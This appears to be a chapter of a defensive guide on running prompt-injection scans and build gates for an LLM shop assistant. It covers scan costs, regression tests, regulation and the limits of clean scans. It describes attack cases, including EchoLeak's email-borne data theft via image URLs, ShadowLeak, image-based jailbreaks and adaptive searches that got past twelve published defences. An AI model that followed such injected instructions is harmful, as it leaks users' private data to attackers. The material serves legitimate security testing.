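Writing a threat list at this stage takes little work because there is no code yet to change. The developers can start their discussion with the new edition of OWASP's top ten risks for LLM applications (OWASP, 2026), but they still have to turn each relevant risk into an entry point, a goal and a failure event. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) suggests another question for this meeting: does the model make significant security decisions without a human in the loop? If the developers had asked that about refunds, they would probably have noticed that the refund code paid whatever the model requested.

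The short scan belongs in continuous integration (CI), the automated process that builds and tests each change before it joins the shared code. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* describes running PyRIT earlier, as a check before a developer commits a change. Developers may commit dozens of times a day, so the shop would do better to run the scan when someone proposes merging the work. The same guide warns that PyRIT's tests simulate roles and permissions, so passing them doesn't show whether the shop's real ownership check works.

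The nightly scan is long enough to include the full stock library and attacks on the email route, which take longer because the test mailbox has to be restored each time.

Human testers are most useful for failures that nobody has written a detector for. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) gives an example from a car maker's Japanese chatbot. When testers asked in English about the legal blood alcohol limit, it answered with the law of English-speaking countries. A scanner that checks only for leaks and insults would have passed that reply.

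### Why a gate can't fail on every success

A build gate is a rule that stops a change from going live if its tests fail. In ordinary software, one failed test usually blocks the build. That works because the same code normally gives the same result each time.

Suppose the shop applies this rule to its nightly scan. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 2,500 attempts is

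1 − 0.999^2,500 ≈ 92%

The gate would block the build on about 11 nights out of 12, even if nobody had changed anything. With a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, it would block the build just as often even if the assistant never failed.

A smaller scan raises fewer alarms but misses more. At the same 0.1% rate, 60 attempts produce at least one success about 6% of the time. A team that merges 20 changes a day would see roughly one build a day blocked for reasons unrelated to the change, and its developers would soon rerun failed scans out of habit. A change that raised the success rate tenfold, to 1%, would pass the 60-attempt scan 55% of the time, or 79% if the developer may rerun it once.

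### A gate based on severity

The developers should still block a release on any confirmed unauthorised action, such as a refund for undamaged goods or a lookup that returns another customer's order. Even if an attack wins a refund only once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who knows about it can send a thousand emails. Zero tolerance is practical here because code can prevent these actions. Once the refund function checks the damage record, the payment records should never show a refund for an undamaged kettle. If one appears, the check has a gap that the developers can find and fix.

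"Confirmed" means the records show that the action happened and a person has ruled out a test error, such as counting a refund left over from the previous attempt. The developers should also try the attack on the build that customers are using. If it works there too, blocking the new build won't protect those customers, so the developers should treat the finding as an incident, switch off the refund tool until they have a repair, and let that repair through the gate.

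For lesser failures, such as promising a discount, they can set a threshold. Suppose the nightly scan makes 500 attempts to get that promise, and the shop will accept a success rate of 1%, or about five successes. If the gate blocks at 11 or more, an assistant at the accepted rate will be blocked just over 1% of the time, while one whose rate has risen to 3% will be blocked nearly nine times in ten. A rise to 2% will often get through, so the threshold reliably catches only large changes.

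Those figures hold only if attempts are independent, but repeats of one attack tend to succeed or fail together. Before the threshold is used to block anything, the developers should run the scanner with it on an unchanged build for a few weeks and count the false alarms.

Comparing a new build with the last release can detect a smaller change. When an attack succeeds on the new build, the scanner can run it another 20 times on each build. Five successes on the new build and none on the old would be fairly strong evidence of a regression, since all five would fall on the new build only about 2% of the time if the two were equally vulnerable. The first success shouldn't count, because it is the reason the attack was chosen for retesting. Developers also need to keep the absolute threshold, because otherwise ten releases in a row could each be slightly worse than the one before and still pass.

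If the assistant requests an improper refund and the code rejects it, the gate can let the build through and open a ticket. A rise in rejected requests means the shop is relying more on the code to block them.

Finally, the gate should treat missing results as a failure to test. If the endpoint was down for half the night, a count of zero successful attacks is worthless. The shop might refuse to pass any scan in which more than 2% of attempts have no usable result.

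Someone will eventually need to override the gate. Booth and colleagues suggest human review and approval for security checks beyond a risk-based threshold. The development team can name one person who may override the gate, and require a written reason and an end date for each exception.

### What a scan costs

The charge for calling the model is

cost = calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

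The nightly scan makes 2,500 calls. If each call sends 3,000 tokens and gets back 300, the scan uses 7.5 million input tokens and 750,000 output tokens. At Anthropic's 2025 list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the scan costs $22.50 + $11.25 = $33.75. The short scan costs 81 cents. Prices vary widely between models, so the developers should use their own provider's current prices.

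The real bill could be lower, because every call repeats the same system prompt and many providers discount repeated text. It could also be much higher. Providers charge for reasoning as output, and 1,500 tokens of reasoning per reply would raise the total to $90. An assistant that looks up an order also calls its model at least twice, once to request the lookup and once to use the result.

A conversation costs more than the same number of separate messages because the application normally resends the whole history with each call. Suppose an attacker LLM sends ten messages of 200 tokens each, the target's replies are 300 tokens each, and the first call has 3,000 input tokens in total. Each later call then has 500 more input tokens than the one before. Over ten calls, the target processes 52,500 input tokens and writes 3,000. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the conversation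 costs 15 times as much as a single message.

The attacker LLM and the judge also read the growing conversation. The table assumes both cost the same per token as the target. The attacker LLM has 1,500 tokens of instructions. The judge starts with 1,000 tokens of input and writes 100 tokens after each reply.

| Scan | Target | Attacker LLM | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 single messages, checked by a program | $33.75 | | | $33.75 |
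| 2,500 single messages, checked by a judge | $33.75 | | $11.25 | $45.00 |
| 2,500 ten-message conversations with a judge | $506.25 | $356.25 | $281.25 | $1,143.75 |

The last scan costs about 34 times as much as the first, so it belongs before a release, probably at a tenth of its size.

Staff time can cost more than the model. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, 2,500 of them will produce about 125 false flags. At two minutes each, reading those takes more than four hours every morning. The shop should use canaries and payment records wherever it can, and use the judge only for the roughly 500 replies that need it. That leaves about 25 false flags, which take less than an hour to read.

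Outside testing is far more expensive than scanning. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives prices from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full system. A year of the shop's nightly scans, at $33.75 each, would cost about $12,300 in model fees. If the shop does hire testers, it can evaluate them using the criteria in OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*.

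### Turning findings into regression tests

A regression test checks that an old failure hasn't come back. For the kettle attack, the developers save the hostile email, the employee's request, and the starting mailbox and payment records. The test fails if that order is refunded. The developers also save a matching legitimate case, a refund for a kettle that did arrive damaged.

The number of repeats depends on how often the attack used to succeed. The kettle email succeeded in seven of 20 runs, or 35%. If it came back at that rate, five tries would miss it about 12% of the time and ten tries about 1%. An attack that succeeded only 5% of the time would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed again, so it belongs in the nightly scan.

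The suite should also include the direct test of the refund function, which needs no model. The test runs in a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time, so any failure should block the build.

OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness* is an open-source project for running such tests in CI. It uses a common format for scenarios, checks what the agent did against stated rules, and saves a trace of each run. The project is at the incubator stage, and its page describes several of these features as planned, so the shop should try it on a few scenarios before moving all its tests there.

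Teams still need new attacks as a regression suite grows, because the suite contains only failures that somebody has already found. Attack techniques reserved for retests should stay out of the suite.

### When old results expire

A scan result applies to one combination of model, prompt, tools and data. If any of these changes, the old result is still evidence about the new combination, but not a measurement of it.

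Model updates are the clearest case for rescanning. VeriGrey could hardly break the newer Gemini model, but ASPIRE often could, so neither the old results nor a repeat scan with VeriGrey would have shown how vulnerable the model was. A rescan therefore needs a new adaptive search as well as the old attack library.

Providers often offer a model under a general name, which they redirect to newer versions, and a dated name, which stays with one version. The shop should use the dated name, because otherwise its assistant could change without anyone at the shop doing anything. Providers also retire old versions, so the developers should schedule the rescan well before the retirement date, while they can still go back to the old version.

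Nightly scans from periods when nobody merged a change are worth comparing, even if the team uses a dated model name. If the attack success rate jumps from 1% to 6% with the same scanner and the same build, something outside the team's code has probably changed.

New data can matter as much as a new model. If the shop lets the assistant read product reviews, anyone who can post a review can put text into its context, and no earlier scan will have tested that route. OWASP's guide mentions a thesis in which adding document retrieval made the same LLM more factual but less emotionally intelligent. The shop should also save a copy of each outside tool's description and rescan when the text changes, because the courier can edit its tool's description at any time.

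### What to record

Without good records, the developers can't tell whether a new success came from their change, a different model or a better attack.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Versions of the application, system prompt, model and tool descriptions | Shows which assistant the result applies to |
| Versions of the scanner and attack library | Separates a weaker assistant from a stronger scan |
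| Names and instructions of the attacker LLM and judge | Explains changes in attack quality or scoring |
| Seeds, temperature, number of tries, filters and time limits | Allows a close repeat of the run |
| Starting mailbox and database | Allows a replay from the same state |
| Full transcript, including retrieved text, tool calls and errors | Allows someone to trace the cause |
| Detector's score, human verdict and any decision to overrule the gate | Shows who decided what, and why |

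The temperature setting controls how much randomness the model uses when it picks each token. Because a repeat run may still give different replies, the transcript is the only reliable record of what happened.

OWASP's guide recommends keeping tamper-proof logs of prompts at every stage, before and after the application adds retrieved text or rewrites them. The shop should restrict access to these logs because they contain working attacks on its assistant, some of which may remain usable for weeks if a repair is incomplete.

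### What official guidance asks for

OWASP's voluntary guide recommends running automated tests in CI from early in development, reviewing the results by hand, and testing again after a repair. It advises frequent assessments, "ideally weekly or even more often", because model outputs vary. It also warns that passing or failing most of an automated tool's tests doesn't establish whether a model is secure.

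The guide is less helpful on gates. It recommends setting thresholds from repeated trials and gives the example of flagging a prompt that succeeds after 15 attempts, but it doesn't derive a threshold or relate it to the harm an attack could cause. Its four severity levels, from critical to low, are a better starting point. The shop could treat an unauthorised refund as critical and an improper promise as medium.

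OWASP recommends reporting a finding when injection attempts don't trigger the alerts they should. The shop could test this with almost no extra work, because the nightly scan already sends hundreds of attacks to the test copy. The developers can connect the copy to their monitoring system and check that somebody gets an alert.

OWASP has since produced a longer manual. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, the manual divides a test into eight phases and was open for public comment in July 2026. For each confirmed attack, the manual calls for a regression test in CI and a rule that helps the monitoring team recognise the attack.

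Booth and colleagues' NIST guidance is also voluntary for private companies. It covers makers of AI models and organisations that, like the shop, build software around someone else's model. Booth and colleagues recommend that an organisation define criteria for security checks, track them through development, and configure its tools to produce evidence of the work. They also recommend that it archive its reasons for choosing the model with each release, and consider updating its threat model for later model versions.

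The guidance does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems. A team that followed only this document could have good evidence about the build it released but no plan for what to do if the provider later replaces the model. Booth and colleagues describe the document as a starting point rather than a checklist, and say each organisation should adapt it to its own risks.

The EU AI Act is law, but the testing duties in the version adopted in 2024 fall mainly on organisations unlike the shop. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must test them before putting them on the market. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, which is closer to the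 shop's counting rule than to a gate that fails if any attack succeeds. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical documentation must include dated and signed test reports.

An assistant that answers questions and refunds damaged kettles isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The shop's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This could change if the shop gave the assistant a new job, such as deciding which customers may pay in instalments. That could involve assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list. The developers should therefore add a legal check to the threat-list meeting and look up which duties have started to apply.

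Data-protection law is more directly relevant to the shop as it stands. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing their security measures. Testing whether customer A can obtain customer B's order would be an obvious part of such a process, although the article doesn't mention prompt scanners.

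### How teams use scanners in practice

Little published evidence shows how ordinary development teams use these tools. OWASP's guide describes red teaming at five unnamed but influential AI organisations. Several combine automated attacks with human review, and one has had a formal programme since 2018. These are large organisations with specialist staff, and the descriptions omit how often a scan blocked a release and how many findings were false positives.

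Only 5.2% of participants in the security company Dreadnode's online hacking challenges used automation, according to its study *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025). Manual attempts succeeded 47.6% of the time, and automated ones succeeded about 22 percentage points more often. Participants chose their own methods, so those who automated may simply have been more skilled. All of them were also solving puzzles for practice, without a development team's release dates or backlog of other bugs.

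OWASP recommends tracking the false-positive rate, the time taken to detect a problem and how well repairs work. Developers could also track the share of blocked builds that somebody overruled. If they overruled 30 of 40 blocks in a quarter and all 30 were false alarms, they should fix the detector or the threshold before adding more attacks to the scan.

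## What a clean scan leaves unknown

Suppose the shop's nightly scan goes a month without a successful attack. If the detector makes no mistakes, 2,500 failed attempts a night mean those attacks almost never work. They are much weaker evidence about attacks the scan didn't send or routes it didn't use. The scanner may also have stopped too early, or a flaw may appear only when several components work together.

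### Untested routes, untried techniques and too few attempts

A scanner that sends only text can't show how the assistant handles the photos that customers often attach when they report a damaged kettle. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test of a model that accepts images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers put the request in a picture.

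Some attacks on an application don't involve a prompt. In another Microsoft test, an AI video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing component, so an attacker could reach the service's internal resources by uploading a crafted video file. A prompt scanner would not find this flaw, so the shop still needs ordinary security testing for its upload page.

A scanner can also send its attacks by the right route but never try a technique that works there. Damianakis and Psounis report that the usual benchmarks for agents' defences cover only two to four of the six classes in PIAtlas. Attackers facing a live defence used faked sources, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than those benchmarks do. A team that takes its stock attacks from benchmarks may have the fewest tests for the techniques that real attackers prefer.

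A scanner can use the right technique and still miss a vulnerability because it makes too few attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) describes an automated attack on a chatbot guarding a hidden database table that first succeeded on the 614th attempt. A scanner limited to 100 attempts would have reported a pass. The successful reply began with a refusal and then listed the table's contents, so a judge that relied on the opening refusal might have missed the leak.

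### EchoLeak: a flaw in the combination

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's internal data by emailing an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using people's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. When the employee later asks Copilot about their work, Copilot retrieves the hostile email along with internal documents. It follows the email's instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

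This is the link attack from the shop's list of worries. It got past three defences already in Microsoft's product: a filter for injected instructions, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a rule limiting where the page could load images from. If the image rule alone had held, the employee would have had to click a link before any data left.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on June 11. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

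Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak is the first known prompt injection that could extract data from a production AI system seems too strong, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product. A researcher reported that attack in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. It also began with an email and collected data from the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link. A regression test for it would have covered email as an entry point, but if the test waited for a click, it would have missed EchoLeak, which didn't need one.

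A scan of the bare model could have shown that Copilot's model would write confidential details into an image address, but not whether the product would block the result. A scan through the chat window would have missed the attack because the hostile text arrives by email. A test of the whole application could have revealed EchoLeak. The testers would put the attack in a mailbox and a canary in a separate internal document, then ask a question that makes the assistant retrieve both. They would open the answer in a real browser, under the live product's rules, and check whether the canary reached their collecting server.

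Even that test could easily have come back clean with stock attacks. If the input filter had blocked them all, the scan wouldn't have revealed the gaps behind it. Testers can look for such gaps by switching off the filter in the test copy and rescanning. A test copy also normally blocks outside traffic, so the scan can miss data leaks through a service that the live page is allowed to contact. Testers should therefore replace each approved service with a stand-in that logs what it receives.

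A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make Deep Research find private data in the inbox and send it to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, after a report in June. A test that monitored only the browser would have missed the leak, but a server set up to collect the data would have recorded it.

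### Twelve defences under stronger attack

The largest published demonstration of how misleading a clean result can be is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested against fixed collections of known attacks or used general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence.

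Nasr and colleagues chose attack methods to suit each defence, including an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised attacks. They ran the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The table compares the search with a single fixed template from the benchmark. The last column shows how much of its ordinary work the agent completed with each defence.

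| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
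| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The problem is clearest in the GPT-5 Mini columns, where every row is a clean scan with the fixed template, even the row with no defence. The search then broke between 47% and 81% of the scenarios. It needed far fewer than 800 attempts in most of them. With no defence, half of its successes came within 58 attempts.

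The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, the fine-tuned model, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, failed against 98% and 100% of the trained attacker's attempts, respectively. StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case. Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden key to detect injections, missed almost none in its original tests, but the trained attacker got past it every time and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy.

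The researchers also held a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to go in a tool's result and saw how the agent responded. Collectively, they beat every challenge, although most submissions failed. Against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rounds to 0.0%.

These results don't show that every kind of defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan their actions before reading outside data, because most of the selected attacks couldn't succeed against those systems. They also didn't test limits in an application's own code, such as the shop's damage check.

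The models also date from 2025, and the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be much smaller on newer ones. On Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, the full AutoPI search broke only two more scenarios than the fixed template. The model may be much harder to attack, or the public search methods may have fallen behind, but the experiment can't show which.

### People and automated attackers

If a scan can miss so much, the shop may wonder whether to spend its next thousand dollars on more computing or on a human tester. Dreadnode has the most data on this question, from its platform Crucible, where users solve puzzles by trying to extract a secret string from a protected model. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 puzzles between February 2024 and March 2025.

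Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. These rates count all of a user's attempts at a puzzle together. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

The comparison is weaker evidence for automation than it seems, because Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using a program, partly from the number of messages. They initially labelled sessions of more than 1,000 messages as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two LLM judges for less obvious cases. Someone who gave up after six messages would therefore usually count as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so part of automation's advantage may come from persistence.

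People also chose their own methods. Mulla and colleagues point out that nobody writes a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, which helps explain why successful manual solutions were faster. They recommend combining human ideas with automated testing, but their results don't establish that this is best. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their puzzles, while those who combined manual and automated methods solved 63.1%. The mixed group may have had harder puzzles, or may have turned to a program only when they were stuck.

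Bullwinkel and colleagues describe Microsoft's experience with red teaming, not a controlled comparison. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, and the growing workload had made fully manual testing impractical. They say automation helped them cover more risks and estimate how often a failure occurs, but they don't report how many flaws people found that the tools missed, or how many the tools found that people missed.

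Human testers can combine techniques into a single attack. In one operation, testers wrote prompts by hand in a low-resource language to discover an application's internal functions, then handwrote an indirect injection that made it write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A scanner that tried each technique separately, in a fresh conversation every time, would probably have missed the sequence.

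Both firms have an interest in the answer. Dreadnode builds red-teaming tools, and its study favours automation. Microsoft develops PyRIT, which Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend, although they warn against using it to remove people from red teaming.

Nasr and colleagues compare their search with human competitors more directly, on 29 scenarios that both attacked. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people could try each scenario, and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

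The crowd's perfect score is therefore a poor guide to what two testers can do for the shop in two days. The developers would probably do best to use the search for single emails and chat messages, and have the testers look for sequences that involve several tools. If a tester finds a promising idea, the scanner can try hundreds of versions of it.

### The dispute over false assurance

Critics argue that a clean scan encourages trust in a system whose basic flaw remains. David C wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully fixed because LLMs are "inherently confusable". He advises organisations to assume that some risk will always remain, limit what an attacker could do with the model's tools, and watch for signs of attack. He adds that an LLM may be the wrong choice if they can't accept the remaining risk.

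David C doesn't discuss scanners, but if nobody can remove the flaw behind prompt injection, as he argues, a clean scan can mean only that the attacks it tried failed to exploit that flaw. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A vendor who presents a clean scan as proof of security deserves the same suspicion.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed industry cases and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and made a broader version of the criticism. They wrote that significant questions remained about what red-teaming means and what role it can play in regulation. They consider red-teaming valuable, but think that presenting it as a remedy for every possible risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that does little to protect anyone.

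The AI developer Anthropic has raised the same concern about fixed attacks, warning in a system card quoted by Damianakis and Psounis that known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

Defenders of scanning make a more modest claim, that scans catch known, easily found failures early and show whether a change made things better or worse. Nasr and colleagues' own table supports the first part, since one fixed template, tried once, broke 30% of the scenarios on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who found that before release would have learned something important with very little effort.

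Known failures matter because many attackers don't need anything new. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing simple techniques first because, they argue, real adversaries are more likely to use them. Part of their evidence is a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to evade a phishing detector, where attackers used tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. The study was about image recognition, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection. But it makes sense that a thief who can get a refund with a published attack won't train a model to find a new one.

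The evidence that scans measure change is mixed. On Gemini, the fixed template correctly ranked PIGuard as the strongest defence in the table, in a tie with MELON, but it greatly exaggerated the benefit. PIGuard reduced the template's success rate from 30% to 0%, but the search's only from 100% to 71%. On GPT-5 Mini, the template couldn't measure any change because its attacks already failed without a defence. A team whose scan has been clean for a month has the same problem, since the scan might return zero whether the next release is much safer or much weaker.

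The critics and defenders of scanning therefore disagree less than they appear to. The critics' evidence shows that a clean scan can't establish that an application is secure, but not that teams should stop scanning. Scans do find real failures, as the defenders' evidence shows, although none of these studies measures how many attacks on live applications scanning has prevented. Reporting a scan's result without its limits gives false assurance. The shop's developers could write that no attack obtained a refund in 2,500 attempts through chat and email, name the scanner and attack library, and list customer photos as untested. A manager could then see that adding photo uploads would require a new test.

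### When laboratory attacks overstate the risk

Laboratory attackers often know far more than a stranger could, so a high success rate in a research paper shouldn't be read as the chance that a real attacker will succeed. Hofer and colleagues assume full knowledge of the agent's design, and their single-scenario attacks also use the user's exact request and the contents of the simulated environment. AutoPI's attacker sees the agent's tool calls after every failure. Damianakis and Psounis call their assumptions deliberately permissive and say that their success rates don't estimate the risk from real attackers.

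An outsider attacking the shop by email would have to send each version of the attack separately, wait for an employee to ask the assistant about it, and guess why it had failed. Usually the only feedback would be whether a refund arrived. A search that takes 58 attempts in a laboratory could take that attacker months. Each failure also gives the shop a chance to notice the attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because they can reveal an attacker still refining an attack.

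The laboratory figures are more realistic for the chat window, where a customer can see every reply and try again within seconds unless the shop limits messages. Few people will make many attempts. Half of Crucible's users made 18 or fewer across all the puzzles they tried, even though they came to the site to attack models. But the most active user made 37,698, and the shop has to plan for people like that when the reward is money.

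If the shop uses a hosted model, an attacker can also buy access to the same model, build an imitation of the assistant, and practise on it hundreds of times without the shop seeing. The imitation would lack the shop's exact prompt and tools, but that may not matter much, since Hofer and colleagues' universal attacks worked as well as those written for a known request. Practising on a cheaper model would be less effective, because attacks developed on small open models rarely worked on GPT-5.

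A defence isn't necessarily safe just because the attacker doesn't know how it works. On Llama 3.3 70B, Nasr and colleagues' search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time without any information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

The lack of known victims is weak evidence that the real risk is lower than laboratory results suggest. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers through EchoLeak, despite the flaw's high severity score. But a leak like ShadowLeak's may leave no trace that the victim can see.

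Overestimating the risk also causes problems. If the shop responded to a success rate of 100% by installing PIGuard, it might see a drop like Gemini's in the table, where the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 74% to 39%. Many honest customers would then have to wait for an employee.

The developers can get a more useful estimate by running the search under two conditions. In the first, the attacker LLM gets five emails per scenario and learns only whether a refund arrived. In the second, it gets 500 attempts and sees every tool call. If attacks succeed only under the second condition, the shop has some time to fix the flaw, unless even one success would do too much damage. For refunds, the developers should still design for the stronger attacker, because the damage check takes almost no effort and works however many attempts the attacker makes.
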